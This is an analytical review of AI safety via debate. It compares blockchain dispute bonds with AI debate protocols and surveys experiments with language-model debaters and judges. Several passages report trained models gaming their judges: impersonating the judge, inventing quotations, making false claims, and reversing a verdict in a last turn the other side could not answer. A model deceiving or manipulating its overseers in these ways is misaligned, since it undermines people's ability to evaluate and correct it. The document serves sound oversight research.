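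Designers who can't guess the attacker's budget can require a larger bond for each additional result. If the first bond is 1 ETH, the second 2 ETH and so on, 100 false results cost the attacker 5,050 ETH in bonds. An honest party that posts last needs a bond of 101 ETH, plus fees. Alvarez and colleagues think this could work well with one or two levels, but the advantage grows very slowly with three or more.

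Arbitrum's system has three levels and fixed bonds. A party posts 3,600 ETH to back a result, then 555 ETH and 79 ETH for claims at the two finer levels. An attacker who posts ten false results forfeits 36,000 ETH. The honest side may have to respond with ten bonds of 555 ETH, or 5,550 ETH in total, but it later gets them back. The attacker puts up about 6.5 times as much, close to the ratio of 6.46 that Arbitrum reports with fees included. A higher ratio would make every bond larger, because each must be a multiple of the bond one level down. Arbitrum estimates that a ratio of 1,000 would require a bond of 1 million ETH, then worth $2.56 billion.

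The bond also has to discourage people who only want to cause a delay. In October 2024, Arbitrum One held about $3.4 billion in assets. If everyone wanted to withdraw at once and could earn 5 per cent a year elsewhere, a week's extra delay would cost them about $3.3 million. The 3,600 ETH bond was worth about $9.2 million at Arbitrum's exchange rate, nearly three times that cost.

The cost of a delay depends heavily on how many people are trying to withdraw. Shoup criticises the 3 ETH bond that Dave's designers suggested, because one false result could delay withdrawals by 1.75 days. He estimates that this delay would cost around 200 ETH if everyone were withdrawing. When a commenter asked about ordinary conditions, he calculated a cost of only 1.4 ETH, so the suggested bond may be adequate on most days. A single withdrawal of 100,000 ETH would raise the cost to about 24 ETH.

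Shoup also suggests a way to cap what a flood costs the honest side. A short cryptographic proof can show that a program ran correctly, and Ethereum can check it cheaply. Proving every hourly result might cost $14 million a year, but the honest side could prove a result only when about ten false results competed with it. By his estimate, defending a result would then cost at most about 1.8 ETH, however many false results the attacker posted.

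### Little experience of real disputes

BoLD has run on Arbitrum One since 12 February 2025. Anyone can now post or challenge results there, but Arbitrum planned to keep limiting this to approved parties on its smaller chain, Nova. Nova held only about $46 million, so a $9.2 million bond would have equalled a fifth of the funds it protected, while a smaller bond would have made it cheap to cause delays.

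Real disputes seem to be rare. A commenter on Shoup's post complained that the halving game is "really not happening". This could be because the bonds deter attackers or because few people want to attack. The case for BoLD depends on proofs and cost estimates, since there is little experience of it defeating a flood.

Successful deterrence may also make honest parties careless. If nobody ever posts a false result, checking seems like a waste of effort, but the system is safe only if somebody checks. Arbitrum acknowledges this problem and suggests that later versions could test whether validators are paying attention and reward those who are.

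### Why AI debate is harder

Each step of a blockchain program has exactly one correct result, so an honest party can run the whole program, compare its history with a rival's, and always tell which half of the rival's history contains the first mistake. Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* estimates that the most demanding part of a dispute costs about $2.50 in rented computing time.

Bonds would be much less effective against an obfuscated argument. The honest side has to guess which branch contains the flaw and would usually lose its bond, so raising the bond would discourage the honest side more than the dishonest one. The chance of detection in the deterrence condition for court penalties is close to one for a blockchain program but close to zero for an obfuscated argument.

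Honest mistakes are also a bigger problem in AI debate than in blockchain disputes. In a blockchain dispute, a party that runs the right software correctly can't lose its bond by misjudging a step, so a severe penalty does little harm to honest parties. Honest debaters do misjudge steps, so a large bond would discourage them too, much as severe court penalties discourage honest litigants. The recursion payments in the 2020 experiments were small partly because honest debaters also had to pay them.

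### Honest parties without enough money

Nehab and Teixeira object that large bonds exclude poor participants, so if the bond rises with the value at stake, only wealthy parties may be able to challenge a false result. If the bond stays fixed, delaying the decision may eventually be worth losing it. Their tournament doesn't depend on bonds to find the correct result, although bonds can reimburse the winner.

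Arbitrum replies that anyone can check results for free and alert others to errors, and that only one honest party needs to post a bond. People who can't afford 3,600 ETH can pool their money through a contract that none of them controls, and they get the money back if their result is correct. Defenders who post the smaller bonds of 555 or 79 ETH during a dispute can also receive a share of 1 per cent of what the attacker forfeits.

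Arbitrum doesn't automatically give honest parties the loser's entire bond. If it did, an attacker could post bonds on both a false result and the correct one, get both bonds back, and delay everyone's withdrawals almost for free.

Pooling is a reasonable solution, especially because potential contributors can run the program themselves instead of trusting whoever raised the alarm. However, the ratio of 6.46 excludes the honest side's first bond, so a group that hasn't already posted one could need 4,155 ETH to answer a single false result that cost the attacker 3,600 ETH. The group would have only about 6.4 days to raise the first 3,600 ETH, and according to Arbitrum's FAQ, the feature for contributing automatically isn't available yet.

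*BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) proposes a different solution for the Bitcoin blockchain, in which an honest party uses its winnings to pay for later disputes. A party that can afford only one dispute at first could use the winnings to fund two more, then four, and so on. It could defeat 1,023 challengers in ten rounds without raising more money, but users would have to wait for all ten rounds.

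## Experiments with language-model debaters and with human and model judges

Most experiments with language models use much simpler rules than the formal protocols. They limit the words in each turn, fix the number of turns or check quotations automatically. Few compare debates with and without such a rule, so much of the evidence is indirect.

### Checked quotations

In the 2024 paper *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues gave two debaters a passage that the judge couldn't see and had them argue for different answers to a question about it. Each turn had a word limit, and software marked quotations that matched the passage. Model judges chose the right answer 76 per cent of the time and human judges 88 per cent, compared with 48 and 60 per cent without any help.

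Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used similar rules in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, but added subjects such as mathematics and coding, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) write in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate helped less on these subjects. They suggest that some of the earlier gain came from debaters finding evidence for the judge, not from the judge checking arguments better.

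Both studies mainly compared debate with other ways of advising a judge, such as consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer without an opponent. Those comparisons don't isolate the effect of the word limits or the quotation checks.

A quotation check stops a debater from inventing evidence, but not from quoting a real sentence that has little to do with the question. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used broader instructions, which warned debaters that they would lose points for using unverified evidence, repeating an argument or citing the same verified evidence in every round. The instructions also told debaters that winning was the primary objective, "not absolute honesty". The deductions for repetition resemble the recursion payments in the 2020 human experiments, but a deduction that is only described in instructions gives a model less incentive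 to change its behaviour than a loss of reward in training.

### Word limits

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) limited each debater to three turns of up to 100 words to keep human judges' attention. The debates covered little-known developments in science and technology, and roughly half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while consultancy made no significant difference.

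Short debates can therefore correct some mistaken judges. But the percentages correspond to 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 judges, and 53 isn't clearly better than guessing between two options. Every debate had the same word limit, so the experiment didn't test whether longer or shorter debates would have worked better.

Debate helped model judges less consistently. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also tried panels of judges, which don't restrict how the debaters argue. A weighted vote raised human accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, but no panel significantly improved the models' accuracy. When a panel consisted of copies of one model, minority judges who were right gave up their answer more often than those who were wrong corrected theirs.

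The training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, in which Bob's unlimited critiques had overwhelmed the judge, offers some evidence on how tight a limit should be. They trained models with caps of 50, 100 and 150 words on Bob's critiques and found similar accuracy with all three, though they did only one training run for each cap. At 150 words, Bob started using bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the debates.

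Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with a capped critic and 72.6 per cent without one. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3 per cent, so adding the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap. The critic helped more later in training. Without it, Alice's accuracy declined as she learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 per cent of her solutions contained comments impersonating the judge or Bob. With the capped critic, her accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer.

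The 50-word cap didn't make Bob honest. In most runs, his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but his reward depended on the judge rejecting them, and by late in training he rarely conceded. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, which was often fair, but he also raised quibbles that fit easily within the cap, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

Kenton and colleagues also tried a version without a critic in which Alice had to write her solutions as numbered steps, each with a maximum length, so that the judge could check one small piece at a time. Her accuracy peaked lower than in the ordinary version and then fell faster. They suspect that following the format distracted her from the mathematics. Many formal protocols also require small, separate steps, but they have an opponent check them.

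### An extra reason that nobody answers

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how much an argument's style can sway people. Each of 369 participants read one of 68 AI-written debates about four detective stories. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In 64 of the debates, one side used jargon, faulty logic, greater length or anchoring, which here meant returning repeatedly to an early fact.

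The longer version of a case included a second reason in the argument and another in the rebuttal, rather than padding. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears during a party. The main argument against the thief, Fiona, is that her pointed heels could have left marks in the bedroom carpet. A second reason is that she went to the restroom near the bedroom and had a purse that could hide a necklace.

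Across all four techniques, judgments shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. For length alone the shift was 11.1 points, but the interval ran from −0.8 to 22.3, so the experiment doesn't establish that length has an effect by itself. The estimates for the other three techniques were between 7.1 and 9.2 points, and none was individually significant.

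Liu and colleagues left the other side's speeches unchanged, so nobody answered the extra reasons. This makes the longer debates a rough test of how much a dropped argument sways an untrained judge. However, some of the shift may have been sensible rather than biased, because a second piece of evidence can justify changing one's mind.

The researchers had also screened each manipulated debate with six language models, keeping it only if at least one model switched to the manipulated side and none switched away. They regenerated any debate that failed this test. In the ordinary necklace debate, two of the six models chose Fiona. When the side accusing her was given extra reasons, four models chose her in one version and five in the other. When the side accusing an innocent colonel was given extra reasons, one model chose her in one version and none in the other.

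This selection probably makes the effect on people larger than that of a typical long argument. But training would also select for whatever sways the judge, so the chosen debates may better indicate what a trained dishonest debater would produce.

Participants who noticed the manipulation seemed more likely to resist it. Only 30 per cent of participants correctly identified which side was using it, and 48 per cent of them chose that side, compared with 63 per cent of the others. Among participants who explained their verdict, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the others. Both the participants who noticed the manipulation and those who focused on physical evidence may have been better judges already, so we can't conclude that a warning or a checklist would have helped the rest.

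The order of speakers might matter as much as the manipulations. Participants were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. But each story always had the same speaking order, so the difference could also be due to two of the stories being easier.

### What model judges prefer

Kenton and colleagues' judge was biased towards long answers, but some other models aren't. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, had five models judge 50 pairs of answers in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better. Each model's score is the share of pairs in which it preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. With no ties, a score of 0.44 would mean the model chose the longer answer 72 per cent of the time. A second test compared answers that had headings, bold type and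 similar formatting with plain versions of the same text.

| Judge | Preference for longer answers | Preference for formatted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Claude's slight preference for short answers could be due to chance, since there were only 50 pairs. In a separate test, all five models usually preferred a complete answer to one that stopped partway, so they didn't ignore content. The models are older, and newer judges may behave differently.

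A word limit would help the Gemini and Llama judges more than GPT-4o or Claude, but it would not address formatting, which swayed most of these judges more than length did. Two people shown 30 of the formatted pairs preferred the formatted version only 57 per cent of the time on average, so the models were probably not just rewarding readability. Removing bold type and headings before the judge reads a debate would do very little harm to an honest debater's case.

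Language models may also be worse at judging the strength of arguments when there are many of them. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) asked four models to rank the arguments from the play *Twelve Angry Men* by strength. They compared these rankings with a formula that scores each argument according to the arguments that support or attack it. When the models had worked examples to follow, the average correlation was 0.43 for an act with 11 arguments, 0.28 for one with 33 and 0.33 for one with 39.

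The models therefore did worse on the two longer acts, but those acts also differ from the rest in content. The formula doesn't measure truth, and a judge can rank arguments badly and still pick the right winner. A direct test would add claims to one side of a debate and keep everything else the same, including the opponent's word limit. None of these studies did that. Liu and colleagues came closest, but they compared only one reason with two.

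### Judges with a few fact checks

Instead of restricting the debaters, a protocol can let the judge check some of their claims. A 2026 experiment tried this with three invented worlds, each described in about a page. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the description and argued about questions such as whether a blockade had strengthened a country's economy. The judge was either another copy or a much smaller model with 8 billion parameters. The judge couldn't read the description but could query a separate model about whether the text supported a particular claim.

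| Fact checks allowed | Dishonest side's wins, 70B judge | Dishonest side's wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0% | Not tested |

Both judges did worse with a few checks than with none. Each figure comes from 318 debates, except the result for 20 checks, which comes from 39. Zero wins in 39 debates is compatible with a true win rate as high as about 7 per cent, so the result doesn't show that 20 checks are better than none.

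The transcripts suggest two causes. The first was that true claims from the honest side failed their checks, often because of how they were worded. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a group had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said that the group had paid but didn't mention a dispute, so the correct reply was "not addressed". The checking model replied "no", which made the honest side look dishonest. Mistakes like this caused about 60 per cent of the larger judge's new errors.

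The other cause was that the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant claim from the dishonest side and then trusted the rest of that side's argument. This caused about 80 per cent of the smaller judge's new errors. A checked quotation could mislead a judge in the same way, since the software confirms only that the words are in the text.

The larger judge was already right in 98 per cent of debates without checks, so it had little room to improve. The smaller judge had plenty of room to improve but became less accurate with them. A rule that one proven lie loses the debate would have made mistaken checks more serious, because a single one could then defeat an honest side.

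In this experiment, the judge chose what to check. Doubly-efficient debate leaves that choice to the opponent, who is more likely to identify the claim that matters. That might prevent many of the irrelevant checks, but it wouldn't correct a checker's misreadings of the text.

### Whether rebuttals are worth their length

If later speeches add little, removing them would reduce flooding with little loss. Elasky and colleagues tested this with competitive programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed an answer, and a critic, another copy of that model, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. They scored the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well it identifies right answers and wrong ones.

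The table compares debate with consultancy. Its last two columns cover only the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, and show how often the judge worked through the problem itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B and 35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
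| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss 120B and 20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B and Qwen3 4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. The gain for the first pairing fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal later reported in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that the same three pairings also improved in mathematics.

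The successful pairings were those in which the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Each of the five pairings met both conditions or neither, so the experiment can't show which matters more. Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule, but Elasky and colleagues suggest testing both conditions before using debate to provide rewards.

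Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict with and without them in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest a much shorter format of one answer, one critique and a verdict. This would leave little room for flooding by volume, and a judge with limited time could spend more of it checking the critique.

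The main risk for an honest side is that it can't respond to a false critique. That mattered little in this experiment because the critics could agree with a correct answer, hadn't been trained to win, and erred mostly by failing to object to a wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues did train their critic, Bob, to win. When they also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the question, and the judge often believed him.

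In that case, a rebuttal from Alice raised the weakened judge's accuracy nearly to that of the normal judge without a rebuttal. In preliminary runs, the normal judge did no better with a rebuttal. Alice responded with capital letters and accusations of her own, so the rebuttal didn't make the debate more honest in tone. An automatic quotation check would have exposed Bob's invented quotations more easily, but not his false claims about the question.

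Adding turns can also create new ways to cheat. In another 2026 training experiment, the critic spoke last. It learned to call a correct solution correct in its first critique, then call it wrong in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, although the proposer's accuracy still rose. The researchers suggested making the final statements simultaneous. Policy debate addresses the same problem by disregarding new arguments in the last speeches.

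A short format seems reasonable when the judge can check objections. Otherwise, a rebuttal seems worth the added length. But the flaws in these tasks were fairly easy to demonstrate once the critic had found them. For example, one input that makes a program fail is enough to show that the program is wrong. Elasky and colleagues say that the obfuscated-arguments problem doesn't directly apply to their format, so we can learn little from their results about claims that take too much work to check.

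### Training with the formal protocols

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote that the central empirical question raised by their work was how to use the lessons of prover-estimator debate in practical training. They expected that experiments on this might need looser rules than the theory uses. Guan and Hou's attempt with small Llama models, which mostly failed, loosened the rules in one important way.

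Guan and Hou trained Bob to minimise the squared difference between his probabilities and a stronger model's verdicts, rather than rewarding him with whatever Alice lost. If Bob gave a subclaim a 70 per cent chance of being true and the stronger model called it false, his penalty was 0.7², or 0.49, whether or not Alice had noticed the mistake. His failure to improve therefore shows that a small model had difficulty learning accurate probabilities even with direct feedback. The experiment didn't test what would happen if Bob learned from the debate scores in the theorem.

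Some of the measurements also need careful interpretation. In tests before training, a few debates appeared to have perfectly accurate probabilities, but Bob hadn't given a valid probability in those debates. There is even less evidence on the sensitivity-based protocol, since Li and colleagues haven't trained any models with it.
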